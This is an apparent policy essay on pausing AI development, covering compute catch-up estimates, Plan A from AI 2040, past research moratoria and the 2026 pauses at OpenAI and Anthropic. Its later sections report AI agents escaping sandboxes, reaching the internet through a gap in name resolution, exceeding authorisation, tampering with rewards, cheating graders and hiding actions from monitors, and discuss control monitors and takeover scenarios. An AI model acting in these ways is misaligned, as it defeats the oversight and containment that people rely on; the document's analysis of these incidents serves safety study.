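A reader objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had inflated the MIRI estimate. The author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the average from 57 to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. But trends at individual capability levels still ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and newer models may be better trained for the tests. The author's own estimate of catch-up progress is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

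A leaky pause lasts longer if it begins well before the danger point, because a developer that keeps going has to do more than catch up with the leaders. Suppose a dangerous system needs ten times as much effective compute as the leaders had when they stopped. A developer with 10% of their compute then has a hundredfold gap to close, which would take 2.6 years at 6 times a year. Distillation could shorten that somewhat by helping the developer match existing models, but it can't take the developer beyond them. If the leaders had paused just short of the dangerous system, the developer would need only about 1.3 years.

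Small projects may also improve more slowly than these estimates imply. If much of the measured progress came from algorithms that work best at large scale, as the comparison of transformers and LSTMs suggests, a developer with 1% of the compute would benefit less from them. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the rest, and leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. A secret project couldn't easily match that spending, though it could get some of the same benefit by training on the outputs of available models.

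### Would a pause slow algorithmic progress?

Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduces the number of people working on AI capabilities and the compute available for experiments. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past advances would never have happened if compute hadn't become cheaper. The commenter says researchers found them by trial and error and would have skipped many of the experiments if they had cost twice as much. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small tests but fail at large scale. A project with few chips would therefore have trouble telling which ideas work at scale.

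If a pause cut algorithmic progress to half the 2024 pace, a developer with 10% of the leader's compute would need 4.4 years to catch up. At a quarter of the 2024 pace, it would need almost nine years. But Carlsmith worries that governments won't be able to tell whether rivals have stopped algorithmic research. Each may then continue its own in secret because it expects the others to do the same. Even if they all obeyed the limits on chips, they would accumulate algorithms that they could use if the agreement collapsed.

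Inspectors could tighten the limits as algorithms improve. Suppose that at the start of a pause, a project with fewer than 100,000 chips poses no danger. After five years of progress at the 2024 rate, the limit would have to fall to about 550 chips. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to 13, few enough to hide in an ordinary office. At a quarter of the 2024 rate, it would still be about 27,000, the size of a large data centre.

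Carlsmith's guess that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years is therefore more optimistic than when he based it on the 2024 estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a few years is realistic only if secret projects have at most 1% of the leader's compute or the pause slows algorithmic research considerably. A ten-year pause would need much smaller secret projects or much slower research. For it to hold, secret projects could start with at most about 7% of the leader's compute if algorithms improved at a quarter of the pace estimated in 2024, and at most about 0.003% at the full pace.

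### A deadline for alignment research

A smaller overhang is useful even if alignment research makes no progress during the delay, because it leaves more time afterwards. Suppose that the risk from superintelligence is 50% when a pause ends, and that safety work then cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year because researchers have stronger systems to study. If the last 1,000-fold increase takes ten months because of a large overhang, the risk falls to about 46%. If scarce chips make it take nearly four years, the risk falls to about 33%. Limiting chip production can therefore reduce the risk later, but only if someone eventually makes progress, whether in alignment or in the tests and defences that governments can build.

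In a leaky pause, by contrast, the progress has to happen before a secret project catches up. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by a tenth each year, the risk falls only to about 40% if the project catches up after 2.2 years, and to 47% if it catches up after seven months. Those figures assume that the secret project uses the new safety methods, which it might not.

Carlsmith suggests that a restraint regime should reconsider its safety standards if unapproved projects are catching up. The leaders might then resume work, at a higher remaining risk than they would otherwise accept, so that a careless rival doesn't build superintelligence first. He also thinks the first few years of a pause are the most valuable for alignment research, so a short pause could achieve a good deal, but it would probably be too short for slow theoretical research or human enhancement.

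## Rules that tie a delay to safety research

A pause can end because its term runs out, because researchers meet some condition, or because someone breaks it. The strong claim that a delay without alignment progress only postpones a catastrophe assumes that developers will resume afterwards whatever researchers have learned. Governments can instead require developers to stay stopped until there is evidence that continuing is safe.

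### Four designs

| Design | What stops | Research that continues | What ends it | Who decides | If alignment research stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of more capable systems | Anything that uses existing systems | A date | Legislators or negotiators, in advance | Development resumes at the same risk |
| Stop until a condition is met | Training of more capable systems | Anything that uses existing systems | Evidence that the condition holds | Whoever judges the evidence | The stop continues |
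| Step-by-step approval | Any step without an accepted safety case | Work on every system approved so far | Approval, one step at a time | A regulator or rival governments | Nobody takes the next step |
| Halt with a research ban | Training and much AI research | Whatever the rule exempts | A judgment that developers can build superintelligence safely | The governments in the agreement | The halt continues |

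When a fixed-term pause expires, companies can go ahead unless governments agree to renew it. Under the other designs, they have to wait until somebody accepts that going further is safe enough.

Tying a delay to safety research works only if the condition for ending the delay concerns safety. The Sanders and Casar bill would lift its pause once a federal review process is working, and an agency could set up that process even if alignment research had made no progress. The agency would then have to refuse applications to keep development stopped.

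No rule lasts forever, so research has to succeed before the rule collapses. Suppose that research succeeds at a constant rate of *a* a year and the rule collapses at a rate of *c* a year. If the rule has no end date, the chance that success comes first is

*a* / (*a* + *c*)

If the rule expires after *T* years, the chance of success before it expires or collapses is

*a* / (*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *c*)*T*))

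With an invented collapse rate of 5% a year, the results are:

| Rate of research success | Ten-year pause | No end date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 73% | 80% |
| 10% a year | 52% | 67% |
| 2% a year | 14% | 29% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the end date doubles the chance of success when research is slow, but adds little when it is fast. The formula also shows that a very strict rule makes success less likely if it halves the yearly chance of collapse but cuts the rate of research by more than half.

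### The timetable of AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for a slowdown that lets alignment research get ahead of capabilities. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course it calls Plan A and presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as one of six authors. Greenblatt's own Plan A from 2025 also provided about ten years for safety work.

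Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors see a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do something like it. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, summarises the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*. Together with Kokotajlo's account, his summary gives this timetable:

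| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries stop new training runs for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | They stop again, at AI systems about as good as the best human experts |
| Until about 2040 | Those systems work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments hand some final decisions, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they trust, and superintelligence follows |

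The dates are approximate. Kokotajlo at one point puts the second stop in the late 2030s, and Alexander gives the expert-level systems about ten years to solve alignment, although the timetable leaves about five. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the countries can extend the second stop indefinitely. Alexander says the story has superintelligence arrive soon after the handover mainly for narrative reasons, and that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems advise it.

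*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic, as disliking scenarios because they fix assumptions that critics then have to argue within. The most important such assumption here is that researchers solve alignment before the agreement fails. The scenario describes how they could do so, but it is not evidence that they would.

### How Plan A would use the time

Kokotajlo's approach to alignment begins with control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Under this approach, AI systems from other companies monitor everything it does. Testers keep trying to get past these monitors, and developers fix the gaps the testers find. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for AI systems at about the human level, where experts can still judge what the systems do.

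Researchers then vary the training process, observe how the systems' behaviour changes and study what happens inside them. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of well-funded work would produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every new situation. Huge numbers of them would then look for a more reliable solution, possibly a new kind of AI whose good behaviour they could prove.

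Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do so within a few years. Overall, he still expects that the world won't solve the problem in time, presumably because he thinks governments probably won't carry out the plan.

Some of the time would go to safety measures that developers already know about. Current models reason largely in a chain of thought, which is text that people can read. Kokotajlo worries that companies will switch to models that pass their reasoning along as internal numbers. Such models might be five times as efficient, but nobody could read their reasoning directly. A company can give up that efficiency more easily in a slowdown than in a race. Similarly, some coding tasks used in training are impossible to solve honestly, so training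 rewards models for cheating. Companies try to remove these tasks, but racing leaves them little time to be thorough. A slowdown could therefore make AI systems safer in both ways even if alignment researchers had no new ideas.

The alignment roadmap in *AI 2040 Plan A* fits the scenario's long timetable poorly. One of the authors says in the paper that the roadmap assumes Plan C, which has much less lead time. For Plan A, the author mostly hopes that many people with years of access to roughly human-level systems will make progress. *AI 2040 Plan A* therefore seems to plan how a company should use a few months in more detail than how the world should use ten years.

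### Open research and who pays for it

Plan A requires "total research transparency." *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Customers' conversations would stay private. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario advises against publishing the weights of leading models, because secret projects could build on them and terrorists could remove their safeguards.

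Openness would let many more people use the extra time. A university researcher, for example, could test a company's safety claim directly.

Openness would also make new algorithms less profitable, because rivals could copy them at once. This effect is intentional, since it slows capabilities research. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan has too little about rewarding safety research, although its success depends on someone solving alignment.

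This is a serious gap. Companies that want permission to build stronger systems have a reason to want alignment solved, but each can wait for a rival to pay for the research and then use the published result. Governments could pay instead. In the scenario they earn a great deal by limiting and selling rights to computing power and robots, but they spend the money on a dividend for citizens.

As the plan spreads, people could also leave out the safety research. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi predicts that most people will discuss the slowdown, the deal with China, the monitoring of compute, the threat to destroy that compute, and how fast the world would still change. A government that adopted only those parts would have a delay but no plan for alignment.

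### Allocating the chips

Alexander describes a proposal in which inspectors are expected to find 98.5% of existing AI chips. The two countries would put these chips, and all new ones, in licensed data centres that both can audit. Existing data centres could keep serving customers once engineers had fitted equipment that prevents large training runs. Training would move to new data centres whose research is public.

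As a first step without a treaty, Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development. This would slow research without directing it towards safety. A company that gave a tenth of its research compute to safety would be using only 2% of its total compute for safety.

Under Plan A, systems improve mainly because developers use more computing power, while governments hold back algorithmic research. The stock of chips therefore keeps growing, and Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal broke down, countries could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. To prevent this, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from taking them.

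*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites co-author Thomas Larsen's argument that building all these data centres is worthwhile only if scaling quickly has a large benefit, inspections are reliable, and the arrangements for destroying chips are reliable. The benefit could be large if, for example, secret projects are a serious threat. If the chips survived a collapse, the plan would have created a larger overhang than a halt to chip production would have.

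### Judging a rival's safety case

Carlsmith points out a problem with greenlighting when rivals have to approve each other's next step. To judge an American company's safety case, Chinese experts need to know how the company trained its system, but those training methods might help a secret Chinese project build a more capable system. If the company withholds the methods, the experts can't tell whether the safety case is sound. The problem is milder with a domestic regulator, which can read the methods without giving them to a foreign government.

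Plan A accepts that the methods will leak and publishes them for everyone. Kokotajlo argues that this gives away little at present, because AI companies have poor security and China probably gets their algorithms anyway. He also expects secret projects to have too few chips to keep up. The open projects could advance just fast enough to stay ahead, though not much faster, because secret projects would copy much of what the open ones learned.

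Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. That looks optimistic, because by the catch-up formula, even matching a leader that had stopped would take ten years only if the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year, well below the 2024 estimate of 2.8. The project would need more time to pass that level and become dangerous, and Plan A would slow algorithmic research. But Plan A would also give the project every published improvement.

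A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed almost the opposite rule. Only researchers with security clearance would be allowed to see advanced work, sharing it would be a serious crime, and Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories. The commenter feared that researchers would otherwise publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. One reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another was that both governments would still learn of a dangerous algorithm and could run it secretly.

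Kokotajlo describes an audit that might offer a technical compromise. Chinese AI systems arrive on a sealed device, search an American data centre for violations and report only whether they found any. The Americans then destroy the device, and American auditors do the same in China. Nobody has built this technology yet, and it would suit simple rules better than safety cases. A yes-or-no answer can show that a training run stayed below a limit, but experts who disagree about a safety argument need to discuss its details.

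Even with full access, the experts might misjudge whether a system is safe. *AI 2040* says the most likely way for its plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe, especially in the early years, when they have little experience. Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect such a mistake before anyone has built trustworthy expert-level systems. Step-by-step approval requires many of these judgments, whereas a halt postpones them.

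### Halting first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and other MIRI researchers, proposes that countries prevent the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Countries would also ban large training runs and much AI research. The researchers concede that inspections could leak sensitive information. They leave largely open how people should use the time gained.

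*AI 2040* includes a similar option called Plan S, in which existing AI systems keep running but nobody creates new ones. *AI 2040* takes this option seriously but says even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If alignment research succeeded at a rate of 5% a year, it would have a 60% chance of succeeding before the end of a halt that lasted 30 years on average, but only a 9% chance if the average were two years. Kokotajlo says he might prefer Plan S if he were convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

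Halting AI development can also slow alignment research. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that begin with a US–China deal, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one, the players limited compute more and more tightly because they couldn't see how developers were using it. Few researchers could work with AI systems, the systems couldn't do alignment research, and the field made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. The players' assumptions determine such results, so the games illustrate a danger but can't show how likely it is.

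How much a compute limit would harm alignment depends on the kind of research needed. The commenter who wanted to restrict publication had more faith in theoretical work like MIRI's, which needs so little computing power that even a severe limit would barely affect it. The same limit would badly hinder automated alignment research of the kind Kokotajlo plans.

A ban on AI research also needs exemptions for safety, and these are hard to draft. An exemption for studying existing models would allow most interpretability research, but it might not allow researchers to train a new model that is easier to understand, which Kokotajlo counts among the main benefits of extra time. A broader exemption would also allow work that improves capabilities.

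Some supporters of a long halt have a specific use for the time in mind. One commenter said people would use it to enhance human intelligence. An author of *AI 2040* replied that better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors could also prepare the world. A contributor to the project favoured heavy limits on the chip supply while algorithmic research continued more slowly, and thought this alone could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases.

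### Power gained through enforcement

A government that can inspect every large data centre and decide who may train new systems could use that power against its rivals or its own citizens. Carlsmith worries about this, particularly if restraint lasts a long time. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

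Kokotajlo denies that Plan A would create a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and openness would let other countries see what was happening and object. He thinks dictatorship is more likely if AI progress is very fast, because a company six months ahead could then gain an overwhelming advantage, whereas competitors can catch up if progress is slow. Publishing training methods would also make it harder for a president or chief executive to build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them.

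Kokotajlo concedes that these measures might not stop a president determined to become a dictator. In one exercise, developers aligned AI, but the American president took permanent control and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo also accepts that stopping AI altogether might concentrate power even less than his plan.

A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement suggested that a government that believed superintelligence was coming, and was as dangerous as the announcement says, would probably take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. The reader thought a deal with China might be incompatible with private ownership of the technology. If so, Plan A would lose much of its protection against concentrated power, which depends on having many independent developers.

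A ban on AI research takes more policing than a limit on compute. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit by checking a few hundred large data centers, without watching what most people do. To stop researchers from sharing an algorithm, a government has to monitor their conversations and punish them for what they publish. A halt that bans research therefore gives the state more power over individuals, and the longer the halt lasts, the more opportunity the state has to abuse that power.

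### Rules that companies write for themselves

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped this promise, and the company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company without a lead has little to gain from stopping alone. But the change shows how weak such a promise is, because the company that makes it can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

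In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training frontier systems. If governments turned this into law, a company couldn't drop the requirement when a rival caught up. Requiring the safety case before training, and not just before release, also addresses the danger that a system might escape or sabotage research during testing. However, nobody can test a system before it exists, so the safety case would have to rely on smaller systems and on forecasts. A company whose alignment research had stalled would have little new evidence to offer.

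## Pauses that have happened and how the time was used

In 1974 biologists stopped some genetic experiments until they could agree on how to do them safely. Governments and companies have since paused other risky research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their AI work.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he held off. In July 1974 he and ten others, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have complied, and most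 other work with recombinant DNA continued.

The pause lasted about seven months. Berg's letter had called for a conference, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which one team then spent about a year developing. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

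Nobody learned during those seven months whether the new bacteria were dangerous. That evidence came later, from experiments under the new rules. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than in its natural form, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines the same year. This supports Belrose's view that researchers learn mostly by experimenting, but the pause let them agree on precautions first. Laboratories would probably have taken some precautions anyway, because biologists had been asking the Academy to look into the hazard since 1973, but each would have chosen its own.

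Containment was also an easier problem in 1975 than it is for AI. Researchers could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and they did not have to guard against deliberate attempts to escape.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, for example to spread between mammals. Two teams did this with bird flu in 2011, and in 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. In the summer of 2014, a US government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them.

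The pause lasted 38 months. The government paid a consultancy for a long study of risks and benefits, and an advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. Officials took another 19 months to turn them into a policy, so half of the pause came after the analysis was finished. Under the policy, a panel reviews the most dangerous proposals before the health department funds them. The department had already introduced a similar review for bird flu experiments in 2013, so it might well have extended that review to other viruses without a pause.

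The review panel examined only a handful of projects in the following years, and in May 2025 a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote stricter rules. The earlier pause is the closest example of a multi-year pause meant to improve institutions rather than solve a technical problem. It produced a modest review procedure that the government later considered inadequate.

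### The six-month pause that didn't happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked them to use the time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter also called for faster work on regulation and public funding for safety research.

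No company agreed to the six-month pause. During those six months, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so even full compliance might have delayed OpenAI less than the letter's supporters hoped.

Some of what the letter wanted happened without a pause. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems before release, and OpenAI founded its Superalignment team. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

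It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed politicians, and some of these plans were probably under way in March. The letter may have made it more respectable to discuss extreme risks, but alignment researchers gained no extra time in those months because capabilities kept advancing.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

The main stops within companies were short, and none covered all of a company's work:

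| Company and date | Length | What stopped | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | about a month | changes to training environments | finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating |
| OpenAI, July and August | two weeks, longer for the largest run | some training of the latest models | isolation, monitoring and wider use of existing alignment methods |
| Anthropic, August | several weeks | higher-risk training environments and some security tests | monitors that block actions as they happen, stronger isolation |
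| OpenAI, September | up to 11 days | training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | searching for ways out of the training environment |

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held its largest planned RL run until 28 August. It did so both because of the break-in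 and because of evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help.

Much of the work was on security. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code, cut more of them off from the internet, and extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power these models use. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% for the training and evaluation themselves, equivalent to losing about two months a year. The monitoring may therefore slow this kind of research more than the pause did.

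OpenAI also applied its existing alignment methods at more stages of training, improved the automated judges that score a model's behaviour, and required stronger evidence of alignment before large training runs could go ahead. These changes needed no new ideas, and the delay helped mainly by getting known methods into use, as with the safety methods that hurried developers leave out.

In OpenAI's tests on very hard hacking tasks, Astra never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems when it had the chance, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so most of this improvement would probably have happened without the pause. The strength of the result also depends on the number of tests, since the true rate could be as high as 3% even after 100 tests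 without an attempt. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models.

The pause also delayed safety research. In mid-August many workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which implies that some of it had been waiting. An order to stop dangerous experiments can easily stop useful ones that run on the same machines.

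Some of the security work would have happened anyway. OpenAI's own rules require stronger protection for a model with Astra's hacking abilities. The company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Altman gave a broader reason for the pause, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

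### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It had an offline copy of the web and was supposed to have no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how the agent found a gap in the system that translates web names into addresses and used it to reach an outside chatbot. The agent tested the connection with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert.

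OpenAI abandoned that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and red-teamed the system (tried to break in or out before an attacker does). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents of its agents going beyond their instructions on federal websites.

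Training resumed on 1 October. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that was 11 days after the pause began. The count seems to start from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own training environment. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that these were its strongest models, so even containing frontier models required access to them. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its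 network. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the work also made other people's systems safer.

OpenAI says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

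OpenAI would surely have closed the original gap without a pause, but it might not have searched as hard for other gaps if its largest runs had continued.

When training resumed, the models had no internet access, partly because of what OpenAI called "the current state of alignment research." OpenAI restarted because it had better containment, not because it had become more confident in the models' motives. The pause therefore lowered a real risk with little or no progress on alignment, at least for models that this containment can hold. The containment would not help against a system that could find flaws faster than OpenAI's own agents.

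### A release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Larsen and colleagues had imagined a case much like this in 2022.

Earlier that month OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it respected such limits. If its successor respected them less reliably, alignment work on one model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next, and researchers may have to redo some of their work from a pause when training resumes. The public waited a month or two for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in late November. Zvi complained that it aims to please graders, which suggests that OpenAI had not found a general solution by then.

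In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with containment during research and alignment tests when staff begin to use a model internally. This order is sensible if nobody can yet be sure that a model in training is aligned, but it means that safety depends on containment until those tests.

### Anthropic's repairs to training

The clearest example of a pause being used for alignment work came before the summer's incidents. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and scoring rules used in RL, faster than it could check them. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month from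 April. It rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, from broken tasks to scores a model could earn by cheating.

Anthropic later tested the effects of such faults by training a model on 80 environments that it could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's released models behaved as badly. The result supports Kokotajlo's argument that companies could remove harmful training tasks if they had more time. It doesn't measure how much the freeze helped, because Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the faults. Some flawed environments also survived, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings, and Anthropic suspects that these environments contributed to the later incidents.

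In early April Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfer was large for a company with about 40 safety researchers in the 2025 count, but the engineers weren't doing alignment research. The effort began about three months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack didn't prompt it.

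Anthropic had spent months improving its security, but the effort did not cover the tests that outside organisations ran for it. In several of these tests, models that were meant to be offline had internet access by mistake and broke into real systems. Casar, the congressman behind the pause bill, points out in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure led Anthropic to search its own records, which it began doing two days later.

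### Anthropic's August pause

After finding the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In that time it built monitors that block an attempted escape before it happens, and strengthened the isolation around its tests. In mid-August, according to Axios, the company said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, so it evidently didn't regard these measures as such a pause. Most of the work had resumed by the end of the month.

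Anthropic also studied why its models had misbehaved. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly said they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran parts of the records with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download from. When the researchers made it clearer in the reruns that the systems were real, the model usually carried on. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

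In a simulated repeat of this case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The August pause can't explain the improvement in Opus 5, which came out in July. Anthropic thinks better training environments are probably responsible, but it found no single root cause and calls the subject "unsettled science". A few weeks were enough to correct a diagnosis and add new tests, but not to stop the behaviour.

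### From weeks to years

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year, 25 days of it would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point, too little to measure. The lack of visible alignment breakthroughs is therefore no evidence that a ten-year pause would fail. Astra's scores improved, but most of the relevant work began before the pauses, so the improvement isn't evidence that a ten-year pause would succeed.

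The companies also chose tasks that suited a short pause. Engineers can tell when they have closed a gap in a network by checking whether agents still get through, but alignment has no such test for when the work is finished. If a long pause ended once containment looked good enough, it might end before researchers had made progress on slower problems.

These weeks are also not a test of what a long pause would do to the field. Staff knew they would soon resume, so they had little reason to change careers or begin a ten-year theoretical project. Rivals kept working. An 11-day halt to training creates an overhang of less than 6% at the growth rate in the earlier overhang example.

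The pauses show that a company can voluntarily stop some of its most valuable work, and that it finds serious faults when it looks for them. The gain-of-function pause is a better guide to how governments might use several extra years. A slow administrative process took up half of that pause, and nobody was competing to finish the research first.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the industry, which needs companies and governments to coordinate. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination across the industry. Anthropic says pacing is meant to give safety and security research time to keep up with capabilities.

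In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These proposals mostly cover how to slow down and how to check that companies are being careful, and don't specify which alignment problems researchers should work on in the time gained. Evaluators can also start work without a slowdown. Anthropic has given METR wide access to staff and records to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks.

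Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said in August that there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments at other companies. That is a reason to share lessons from a pause, but also to worry about stopping alone. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

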